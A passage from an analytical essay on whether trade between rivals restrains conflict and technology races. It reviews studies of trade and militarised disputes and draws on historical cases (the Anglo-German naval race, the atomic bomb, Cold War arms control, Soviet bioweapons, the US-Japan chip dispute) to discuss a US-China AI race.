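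Trade could also affect how willing rivals are to cooperate on safety. Askell and colleagues think companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, and would all suffer if nobody did. They are also more likely to cooperate when they would lose little if others cheated and gain little by cheating themselves. If these conditions apply to states too, sharing the gains from AI would reduce both the harm from a rival's cheating and the reward for cheating, whereas selling a rival advanced chips could increase them.

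## Does trade restrain rivals?

Political scientists and economists have spent decades testing whether countries that trade with each other fight less. Most compare pairs of countries year by year, recording how much each pair traded and whether it had a militarised dispute, anything from a threat of force to a war. Wars alone are too rare to study this way. States fought fewer than 100 wars with each other between 1815 and the early 2000s, under the usual definition of a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 military deaths.

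World totals of trade and conflict don't settle whether trade restrains rivals. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) plots both from 1870 to 2001. Before the First World War, trade grew while disputes were common. Both collapsed between the wars, and after 1945 trade grew rapidly while disputes declined.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Kantian Peace* (1999), by John Oneal and Bruce Russett, covers 1885 to 1992 and finds that economic interdependence, democracy and international organisations each make disputes much less likely. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), by Russett, Oneal and Davis, covers 1950 to 1985 and finds that two bordering democracies were 35% less likely to have a dispute than a typical bordering pair. Trade separately reduced the risk, even after controlling for alliances, relative power and economic growth.

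Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) finds that extensive economic ties made disputes between countries more likely. Her data cover 1870 to 1938 and include 270 disputes and 14 wars. She found no effect on wars, but 14 are too few to rule one out. Trade was most likely to bring peace when partners depended on each other.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure dependence. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, whereas Oneal and Russett used trade with that partner relative to the size of the country's economy. A country that trades very little but does half of that trade with one neighbour looks highly dependent on that neighbour by the first measure and hardly dependent by the second. Oneal and Russett replied to Barbieri in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), using data from 1950 to 1992, and found that trade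 still reduced conflict.

Geography may also have distorted Barbieri's results. Martin and colleagues point out that she didn't account for distance, even though nearby countries both trade more and fight more. She did account for shared borders, but a border variable treats Britain and Italy the same as Britain and Japan, because neither pair shares a border.

A third view is that trade is only part of what matters. *The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke 2007) argues that economic development, free markets and similar interests reduce conflict, and that they explain the peace usually credited to democracy. Gartzke measures free markets by how freely money can cross a country's borders. In 2011 Allan Dafoe objected that this result depended partly on leaving out some observations of communist countries, and found that democracy still mattered once he corrected this and other problems. Neither version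 is very reassuring about the United States and China, since China is not a democracy and restricts capital flows.

### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and his co-authors find that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while each country's trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely. In their explanation, bluffing can lead to war. Suppose two countries quarrel over a border. Both would do better with a deal than a war, but each government knows more than the other about its own army and how much hardship its people would bear. Each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do in a war, to get more concessions. If both exaggerate too much, no deal can satisfy them and they fight.

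The more a war would cost them, the more they can exaggerate before talks break down. For two similar countries, the model gives the chance that a dispute becomes a war as

1 − (*L*/*V*)²,

where *L* is the share of its welfare that each country would lose in a war, on average, and *V* measures how uncertain each is about the other's prospects.

Trade between the two countries raises *L*, because war would interrupt it. Trade with other countries usually lowers *L*. War reduces output in both economies, and a country that buys mostly from itself and its enemy bears the full effect. Buying widely from other countries reduces that effect, so the country has less reason to make concessions.

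This argument works only if a war with one country hardly disrupts trade with the rest, so Martin and colleagues measured the disruption. During a dispute, trade between the two countries runs more than 35% below its normal level, and it takes about 17 years to recover fully. The two countries' imports from other countries fall by only about 5%, and their exports to other countries show no clear change.

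The main analysis covers 223,788 observations from 1950 to 2000, each of one pair of countries in one year. In 1,223 of them, the two countries had a dispute that involved at least a display of force. The table shows the estimated chance of such a dispute in 2000 between countries less than 1,000 km apart, and what it would have been if some or all of their trade had stayed at its 1970 level relative to income.

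| Trade in 2000 | Chance of a dispute that year |
|---|---|
| Actual levels | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| All trade at its 1970 level | 3.67% |

Thirty years of growing trade raised the risk by about a fifth, even though trade between the typical pair of nearby countries grew by 154% relative to income, while their trade with everyone else grew by only 60%.

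The effects are extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart, and Washington is about 11,000 km from Beijing. But distance matters in this study mainly because faraway countries seldom have much to fight about. The United States and China have a serious dispute over Taiwan, so they may behave more like neighbours.

If the finding does apply to them, it complicates plans to share the gains from AI. A country that comes second is safest if it can buy AI from many sellers, because no single rival can then cut it off. But it would also lose less by fighting any one of them, so this arrangement may do the least to prevent a war.

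One exception is a world of only two blocs, where the model predicts that freer trade would make war less likely because neither bloc would have anyone else to trade with. Martin and his co-authors also infer that global trade should help to deter world wars, but they couldn't test this directly.

The other exception is when inputs are useful only in combination. Trade with third countries might then reduce the risk of war, they say, instead of raising it. AI chips are a good example. A data centre with memory from South Korea but no processors is useless, so buying more from one supplier doesn't make up for losing another.

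### Peaceful states trade more

A link between trade and peace doesn't prove that trade causes peace. Peace may instead lead to trade, as Waltz suspected, because friendly governments sign trade deals and companies avoid doing business with a country theirs may soon fight. Martin and colleagues find some sign that trade starts to fall up to three years before a dispute, but the pattern disappears when they use Switzerland instead of the United States as their benchmark.

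One way to separate cause from effect is to see whether trade or conflict changes first. *Causes of Peace*, by Oneal, Russett and Michael Berbaum, does this for 1885 to 1992 and concludes that trade reduces later disputes, especially those in which soldiers die. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but if merchants foresee a war and stop trading, trade will fall first even though its fall didn't cause the war.

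Another way to test this is to compare each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as a shared culture or an old friendship. When Martin and his co-authors do this, the harmful effect of trade with the rest of the world remains, but the benefit of trade between the two countries disappears. They attribute this to poor data on trade between countries in conflict. They may be right, but the benefit would also disappear if friendly countries simply traded more and fought less.

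To get round this problem, they look for changes in trade that were unrelated to disputes between the two countries. One source is the tariff cuts that Europe gave to poor countries from 1971, which increased those countries' trade with the rest of the world. The other is economic growth elsewhere, which changes how attractive a neighbour is compared with other trading partners. Using only these changes, they again find both effects, each statistically significant.

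This is the strongest evidence in the study that trade itself affects conflict. It assumes that the tariff cuts and foreign growth affected disputes only through trade, but a country that exports more to Europe can also afford more weapons. The test also excludes every country that gave such tariff preferences, including the United States, Japan and European Union members, so it is mostly evidence about poorer countries and their neighbours.

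### A model of the United States and China

Statistical studies cannot show how trade affects one particular pair of great powers. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) instead uses a similar bargaining model and detailed trade data to simulate a conflict between the United States and China. Assuming that a war would reduce each country's output by 13%, it estimates that the cost of war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4% of its consumption. Lost trade accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points of this, so most of the deterrent comes from the damage of the war itself.

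Cutting trade still makes war more likely in the model. If the cost of importing from China rose by 25%, American imports from China would fall to about a third of their 2018 level, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully would fall by around 3 percentage points. Mejean estimates that a tariff increase of 20 percentage points, roughly what the first Trump administration imposed, raises the probability of war by 2%, according to VoxTalks' *The Safety Paradox*.

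These results depend on the chance that the two countries would settle a dispute peacefully, which nobody can measure. Mayer and colleagues assume it was 100% in 2018. If it was 70% or less, a modest reduction in trade would make the United States safer on balance, because when war is already likely, making it less damaging matters more than preventing a small increase in the risk.

The model also supports the sceptics' point about leverage, because the country with more to lose makes the concessions that keep the peace. In the mid-1990s that country was China, and its concessions were worth about 0.2% of American consumption. By 2015 they had disappeared because the United States had come to depend more on Chinese goods. So one government can have good reason to resent trade even when it makes war less likely.

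### What states expect from future trade

The American political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade encourages peace when a state expects the trade to continue, but can push it towards war when it expects to be cut off. Two countries with the same trade today could therefore behave very differently if their expectations differ.

A country that depends heavily on trade may be more likely to choose war if it expects to lose that trade, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose continued trade is worth 10 to a very dependent country and being cut off is worth −20, because the country has built its economy around imports. If the chance of being cut off is 10%, trade is worth 7 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). If the chance is 60%, it is worth −8. For a less dependent country, with values of 2 and −4, the averages at the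 same two risks are 1.4 and −1.6. If war were worth −5 to each country, only the very dependent one would choose it, and only at the 60% risk.

Copeland's leading case is Japan in 1941. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets. The freeze soon amounted to an oil embargo. Japan had oil reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering.

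Japan had depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States, and it attacked in 1941 when it no longer expected to get any. The American embargo explains the attack on Pearl Harbor better than it explains why Japan wanted an empire. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937, while it could still buy American oil, and the embargo was a response to its expansion. Copeland replies that Japan's fears began earlier, when the United States and the European empires raised trade barriers during the Depression.

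Expectations are also hard to measure. Researchers have to infer them from memoirs and the minutes of meetings, and anyone who knows that war broke out may be too quick to find pessimism in those records.

If Copeland is right, a government that restricts exports of AI chips should worry about whether its rival expects to regain access, as well as what the rival can buy now. A rival that sees no way to regain access has little to gain from restraint. But it may not respond as Japan did. An army can capture an oilfield and use the oil, whereas captured chip factories would still need foreign machines, parts and engineers. A country cut off from chips therefore has a stronger reason to build its own industry than to seize another country's.

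### Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports. German governments had long defended the trade partly as a way to keep relations with Moscow peaceful. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine anyway, then cut gas deliveries to put pressure on Europe.

Europe and Russia depended on each other, but over different periods. Europe needed gas for the next winter and couldn't quickly replace Russian pipeline gas. Russia could manage for a while with fewer sales, especially since its own cuts drove up the price. In the longer run Russia was more exposed, because most of its export pipelines led to Europe. By 2023 its share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 15%, and its state gas company, Gazprom, had made a huge loss. The prospect of losing money in a year or two is a weak deterrent to a leader who expects to win a war within weeks.

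The trade was also not with Ukraine. In Martin and his co-authors' model, only trade with the country it might attack restrains a state, and Russia's trade with Ukraine had shrunk sharply after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Most Russian gas for Europe once crossed Ukraine, which gave Moscow a reason to avoid a war there. The Nord Stream pipeline, opened under the Baltic Sea in 2011, weakened that reason by giving Russia another route. Even so, some Russian gas kept flowing through Ukraine until January 2025, nearly three years into the war.

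The gas trade seems to have restrained Europe more than Russia. The EU's 2014 sanctions spared gas, and the following year European companies agreed to help build a second Nord Stream pipeline. Russia probably expected, with reason, to keep its customers even if it conquered more territory, so the trade didn't encourage restraint. Nor did trade encourage Japan to hold back in 1941, because Japan expected to lose its oil unless it gave up much of what it had conquered. Trade is more likely to restrain a government that expects to keep it by holding back and lose it by attacking, provided that holding back doesn't require giving up too much.

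Xu concluded that trade should be broader and more balanced, but many governments have drawn a different lesson. According to the Munich Security Conference, Russia's use of energy as a weapon and China's habit of economic coercion have put economic security at the top of the agenda in liberal democracies. In practice, this often means depending less on rivals, which also gives those rivals less to lose.

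### From wars to technology races

These studies count disputes and wars, and a technology race is neither. Two states can race for years, each investing more because it fears the other's progress, without threatening each other. Evidence that trade prevents war is therefore of little use in judging whether trade slows a race.

Studies of military spending come closer, because states arm themselves partly out of fear of a rival. In *Trade costs, conflicts, and defense spending*, Seitz, Tarasov and Zakharenko (2015) estimate a model using data on all three. In the model, when trade between two hostile countries becomes cheaper, they are less likely to fight, so both cut their defence budgets. Other countries then feel safer and cut theirs too. Seitz and colleagues calculate that the worldwide benefit from lower defence spending is about as large as the direct gains from the extra trade. These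 results are simulations based on historical data, and nobody has observed such a chain of cuts after a particular trade deal.

The effect of trade also depends on which countries trade with each other. In the model of Garfinkel and colleagues, two adversaries arm less overall when they trade with each other, but more when each trades with a friendly third country instead. This resembles the result for disputes, but the reason is different, because these adversaries are fighting over resources that trade makes more or less valuable. Selling AI widely to allies while withholding it from China might preserve a useful lead, but it creates the pattern of trade associated in these models with more conflict or more arms.

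Military spending is an imperfect stand-in for an AI race. A government that feels safer can save money by cancelling an order for tanks, but it has much less reason to cancel AI research, which may also bring medicines, exports and tax revenue. Trade might weaken the fear that drives a race while giving AI companies more customers to compete for, and we can't tell from defence budgets which effect would be larger.

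Over 30 years, a large expansion of trade changed the yearly risk of a dispute between nearby countries by less than one percentage point. If the AI race is decided within a few years, trade may also be too slow to change how the rivals see each other, though the threat of losing access to chips or AI services could still affect them quickly.

A better test would examine how fast rivals developed a strategic technology as trade between them grew or shrank. It would have to separate the effect of trade from the effect of political relations, which often improve or worsen along with trade. There have been too few technology races between rivals to do this with statistics alone.

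## What earlier technology races show

Historians know a handful of technology races well enough to compare them in detail. The five in the table below include rivals who traded a great deal and rivals who hardly traded at all. They are not a representative sample, because races that died out early attract few historians.

| Race | Trade between the rivals | Expected prize | What they knew of each other | Safety | How it ended |
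|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, battleships, 1898–1912 | Heavy and growing | Control of the sea, or equality with Britain | Numbers of ships, with some false alarms | Crews skipped precautions to fire faster | Germany fell behind and put its army first |
| United States and Germany, atomic bomb, 1942–45 | None | A weapon that could decide the war | Very little until late 1944 | Scientists accepted a tiny risk of global disaster | Germany had already given up |
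| United States and Soviet Union, nuclear weapons, 1945–91 | Very little | Superiority, later deterrence | Little until satellites, then much more | Both kept weapons ready at the cost of accidents | Treaties, then the Soviet collapse |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–92 | Very little | An advantage in a major war | The Soviet Union hid its programme | Germs escaped from laboratories | Defectors exposed it and Russia renounced it |
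| United States and Japan, computer chips, 1980s | Very heavy | Market share and technological leadership | A lot, from the products on sale | No shared danger | American companies recovered |

### Battleships between trading partners

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed navy bills to build a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted Germany to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, he reasoned that such a fleet would force Britain to accept Germany as its equal among the world's empires.

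In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every earlier battleship, so Britain's large lead in older ships counted for much less. Germany decided to build three of the new large ships a year, then raised the rate to four in 1908, and Britain responded with a massive building programme. By 1914 Britain had 45 of these ships finished or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58% of the British total, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted.

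Trade grew quickly throughout. Germany's exports rose from £230 million in 1902 to £437 million in 1912, and Britain's from £283 million to £487 million, according to Hansard (1913), the official record of the British Parliament. *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) reports that in 1913 Britain did 10% of its trade with Germany, and Germany did 12% of its trade with Britain. Applying those shares to the 1912 totals gives roughly £110 million a year in trade between the two countries, at a time when a dreadnought cost about £2 million.

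Trade failed to stop the Anglo-German naval race mainly because the race didn't threaten trade. British merchants kept selling to Germany while British shipyards built warships to counter its fleet, and no German exporter lost a customer because Tirpitz had ordered another ship. The German government wanted standing as a world power, which it couldn't get by trading with Britain.

Trade also gave both sides reasons to build warships. By 1900 Britain imported 58% of the calories its people ate, so losing control of the sea could have meant starvation at home. Some British politicians also resented German competition. In 1907 Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, reportedly said that Britain was probably foolish not to find a reason to declare war on Germany "before she builds too many ships and takes away our trade." The remark opens *The Anglo-German Trade Rivalry, 1887-1913* (2016), a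 study of how well such fears matched the economic facts.

Germany was also becoming less dependent on the countries it would soon fight. Britain and its empire, Russia, France and Italy bought 48% of its exports in 1900 but only 38% in 1911, according to Econbrowser's *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* (2024). Their share of its imports barely changed. Martin and his co-authors associate this pattern with a higher risk of war, though one country's figures can't confirm their theory.

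The rivals misjudged each other even though ships are easy to count. In autumn 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was secretly building an extra battleship. In fact a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers. The following year a "navy scare" swept Britain, and the government agreed to build up to eight dreadnoughts instead of the four it had planned.

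Competition also reduced one kind of safety. British gunners trained to fire as fast as possible, and many historians think crews left magazine doors open and stacked explosive charges near the guns to save time. Three British battlecruisers blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, killing more than 3,000 men. This danger fell on the navy that took the risk, unlike the shared danger in the AI race models.

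### Did the naval race lead to war?

The British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, but talks to limit the fleets failed. Britain wanted a cheaper way to stay clearly ahead, and Tirpitz could block any deal he disliked. But Germany couldn't afford both Europe's largest army and its second-largest navy, and from 1912 it gave the army priority. 1914-1918-online concludes that the naval race was settled early and did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914.

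Britain built a lead that Germany could not match, which could give some comfort to people who want democracies to win the AI race. However, the same article argues that defeat in the naval race contributed to a panic among German leaders about losing their place as a world power, and that they would not have taken the risks they took in July 1914 without that panic.

Gartzke and Lupu dispute the common view that the First World War shows that trade fails as a force for peace. They point out that between 1871 and 1913, the countries that traded heavily with each other settled a series of dangerous crises without fighting. In the 1911 crisis over Morocco, for example, French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, share prices fell, and German financiers demanded an easing of tension. The Balkan countries traded little with each other and fought repeatedly. The war of 1914 began between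 Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and alliances then drew in the great trading powers.

Their argument is plausible, but they admit they can't conclusively show that trade kept the peace. Strong armies and navies may also have deterred the western powers from fighting. The alliances that spread the First World War drew in countries with a lot to lose. Russia did 45% of its trade with Germany in 1913, and the two were at war a year later.

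A quarrel over Taiwan could draw the United States and China into war in a similar way. But Serbia was poorly connected to the world economy, whereas Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. If Gartzke and Lupu are right, trade should therefore do more to prevent a war over Taiwan than it did in the Balkans.

### Do arms races make war more likely?

Political scientists have tried to answer this by measuring how often disputes became wars when both sides had been arming rapidly. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth, so his index was high only if both were arming at once. He found that disputes were far more likely to become wars when the index was high. Diehl (1983) criticised his index and his coding, and found a much weaker relationship in a new set of disputes. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997)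 then tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The next table includes one of her many comparisons.

| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's index | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found could easily be due to chance, since only 13 of his disputes involved an arms race. Sample found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation with every measure and every set of disputes. Removing the disputed cases from the two world wars, which critics had often objected to in Wallace's work, made little difference. So arms races seem to go with escalation, though far less strongly than Wallace thought.

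Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, pointed out that earlier studies couldn't separate the cases in which arming led to escalation from those in which it deterred a fight. Suppose, for example, that 100 pairs of rivals have an arms race and 100 don't. The weapons deter 80 of the first group from having any dispute, and five of the other 20 pairs go to war. All 100 pairs in the second group have disputes, and ten go to war. A study that looked only at disputes would find that 25% became wars after an arms race and 10% without one, even though the arms racers fought half as many wars. To avoid this error, researchers have to follow rivals through the years without disputes too.

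Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), replying to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, pointed out that the link between arms races and war may also be indirect or spurious. For example, a dispute over a province may lead two countries both to arm and to fight, in which case an agreement on weapons alone wouldn't prevent the war.

Politicians drew opposite lessons from the two world wars. The peacemakers of 1919 blamed arms races and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. After the 1930s, many people blamed the democracies for failing to outgun Hitler, as History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts. The statistics don't settle which lesson applies to AI, because they measure growth in military strength, and most of the money in the AI race comes from companies and doesn't appear in defence budgets.

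### Racing against a rival that has stopped

The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and gave up trying to build one on an industrial scale. The Americans didn't find convincing evidence of this until November 1944, when a team of scientists and soldiers following the Allied armies captured German research papers in Strasbourg.

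A race that starts because of one rival can continue because of another. The American atomic bomb project carried on at full speed after the German threat had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason at the end of 1944, but hardly anyone else left. The government still had a war to win against Japan, and it would have to justify the huge sum it had spent. Rotblat also recalled hearing the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say in early 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

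The project also risked harm to the whole world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, and his colleagues soon judged this extremely unlikely, but some worry lasted until the first test in July 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses the test as an example of competition leading a government to take a risk on everyone's behalf, and cites fear of a German bomb as part of the reason. That fear explains the start of the project better than it explains the test, which took place two months after Germany surrendered.

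It is also only partly an example of carelessness. The physicists took the danger seriously enough to study it, and they got the right answer. But a small group settled the question in secret, and nobody outside the project could check their work. A government racing to build superintelligence might do the same, without a theory nearly as reliable as nuclear physics for judging whether the danger was real.

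The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Soviet spies at Los Alamos helped Moscow test its own bomb in August 1949, sooner than American intelligence had expected. During those years the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor forced it to stop its research, so even a revolutionary weapon did not give its first owner lasting control. But the United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and could add to them only slowly. Software can be copied much faster, so the first country to develop superintelligence might be able to use its advantage sooner.

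### The missile gap

The missile gap shows how a false belief about a rival can lead a country to build weapons. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

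Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a few missiles that could reach America, and that the United States was well ahead. Better information calmed the fear, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

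American officials told the world that the United States was ahead. Most historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's weakness. Correcting the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead reassured Americans, but it left the Soviet Union more exposed, and the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War followed.

A rumour about a secret AI breakthrough would be much harder to disprove than the missile gap was, because a satellite can find a data centre but can't show how capable the models inside it are.

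### Readiness before safety

The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted a higher risk of accidents so that their nuclear forces would be ready to fight. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they couldn't reach him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* notes that he knew this might allow "something foolish down the chain of command" to start a war. He kept the decision secret, so it could do little to deter Moscow.

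In the 1960s the United States kept bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium, and the United States ended the flights after the second. Warning systems also gave false alarms. In 1979 American computers displayed a full-scale Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise, and in 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet system to report American missiles.

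The Cold War practice of keeping armed bombers permanently in the air is stronger evidence that rivalry can reduce safety than the AI experiments are, because nobody would do it without an enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union also learned to reduce some of the risk while competing. The United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with locks that required a code, and in the 1960s it told Moscow about the idea in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. The two governments set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

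Nuclear weapons only have to be ready, and they sit idle most of the time. AI systems are valuable only when they are in use, so a country that wants to benefit from its AI can't hold it in reserve until a crisis.

### Denying technology to the Soviet Union

Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from the beginning of the Cold War, and from 1949 they did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a body in Paris that eventually had 17 members. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, which covered weapons, nuclear equipment and goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers. Any member could veto an exception. COCOM was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the controls under its own laws.

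The controls probably helped keep Soviet computing behind, though it is hard to say by how much, because the planned economy was bad at spreading new technology anyway. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, so they were always following an older design. The Soviet Union also stole and smuggled what it couldn't buy. In the early 1980s Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly sold it equipment for shaping submarine propellers, which American officials said had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find.

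COCOM did not prevent the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear weapons by about 1970. The Soviet Union had the science and factories it needed by then, and it was willing to give the military the best of everything. Denying exports is more promising when a rival's strength depends on something that it can't make and that has to keep improving. This is truer of AI chips than of warheads.

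Keeping allies together was also difficult. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from helping to build a gas pipeline from Siberia, and imposed sanctions on those that went ahead. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, were furious, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. COCOM's members still had an easier task than Washington does now, because the Soviet Union was never an important market for most of them, whereas companies that can't sell chips to China lose some of their largest customers.

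### How the nuclear race slowed

The United States and the Soviet Union traded too little for trade to have had much to do with the end of the nuclear race. Even in the better years of the 1970s, the Soviet Union accounted for only about 1% of American trade, much of it in grain. The two governments tried to link trade with arms restraint. In 1972 they signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms, and a few months later they signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods normal tariffs. Congress then made those tariffs conditional on the Soviet Union letting its citizens emigrate, and in January 1975 the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement.

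China would have reason to remember this if an American president offered it a share in the gains from AI, because Congress could add conditions later even if the president intended to keep the promise. The arms limits of 1972 survived the failure of the trade agreement, which suggests that they did not depend on it.

One explanation is that extra warheads eventually stopped being useful. *The IAEA Solution* points out that the first ship in a fleet matters more than the hundredth. Likewise, a country that can destroy its enemy after being attacked gains little from being able to do so twice. Both superpowers had reached that position by the early 1970s. They could also check each other's compliance with arms agreements, first with satellites and later with inspectors in each other's territory, under the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles.

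They were slow to act on this logic. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, long after building more had stopped serving any obvious military purpose. It fell sharply only when Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and the Soviet Union collapsed.

*The IAEA Solution* compares the race to advanced AI with the race to build the first nuclear weapon, rather than the later competition to build more. A bomb gives a country almost no advantage until it is finished, and then an enormous one. The comparison is not exact because AI is useful at every stage of development, but there may be no level of AI at which a country has enough. If so, the United States and China can't count on the race slowing by itself, as the nuclear arms race eventually did.

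### Civil technology in return for restraint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, is the precedent for the deal that Aschenbrenner would offer China. Countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections got access to peaceful nuclear technology. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear powers within a decade. *The IAEA Solution* reports that about 40 countries have been capable of building nuclear weapons but only nine have done so.

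Civil nuclear technology was only part of the reason countries went without nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and others could rely on American protection, and Washington put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Stafford and Trager still think that civil assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s and also received assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke its assurance in 2014, which will make it harder to persuade another country to give up a powerful technology in exchange for promises.

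Help with civil technology can also contribute to a weapons programme. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not restrain the two countries leading the arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union. It let them keep their weapons and required them only to negotiate about disarmament. It is therefore a better model for persuading other countries to stay out of an AI race than for ending one between the United States and China.

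Inspectors can also tell civilian uranium from weapons uranium by how enriched it is. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. AI may offer no such distinction, because the same model could design both medicines and weapons.

### A treaty that one side broke in secret

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972, it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a convention that banned such weapons but included no inspections. Within a few years the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people.

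In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and they learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it.

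Katzke and Futerman expect whistleblowers to help expose a secret superintelligence project. Vladimir Pasechnik did expose the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, but 17 years after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI race could be over in much less time.

Secrecy probably did more harm to safety than haste did. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Sverdlovsk leak happened because workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. An accident like that can happen in any factory, but the people running a secret programme can't warn the neighbours or tell their doctors what to treat. Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues believed the United States was still racing them to make biological weapons, when it had already stopped.

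The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It could risk being wrong about Soviet compliance because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and losing that race did it little harm. A government that expects superintelligence to overcome its nuclear deterrent would have no such protection.

Biopreparat hid its weapons work inside a plausible civilian business. A large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory, but an AI company could similarly hide weapons work inside a data centre that everyone knew about.

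### The chip war between allies

In the 1980s the United States and Japan fought over the semiconductor industry, the one that matters most to AI today. Japanese companies, with help from a government research programme, came to sell most of the world's memory chips. Intel stopped making them in 1985. American companies accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost, and officials worried that American weapons would depend on foreign chips.

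The two governments signed an agreement in 1986 to stop the cheap sales and open Japan's market to foreign chips. The next year President Reagan accused Japan of breaking it and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. The US government also paid half the cost of Sematech, a research partnership between the Pentagon and 14 American companies.

These fears resemble today's, and so do some of the threats. In a 1989 book, the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Japan never did this, and few people expected the dispute to lead to war. There was little enmity between the two countries, and both had a lot to lose. Japan, for example, relied on American forces for its defence and sold more than a third of its exports to the United States.

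Competing companies also traded with each other. Motorola gave Toshiba access to its microprocessor technology in return for help with memory chips. By 1993 the United States was again the largest producer of chips, mainly because its companies had done well in more complex products. South Korean companies, meanwhile, took much of the memory market from Japan. The country that fell behind in each phase stayed rich and kept buying the leader's products.

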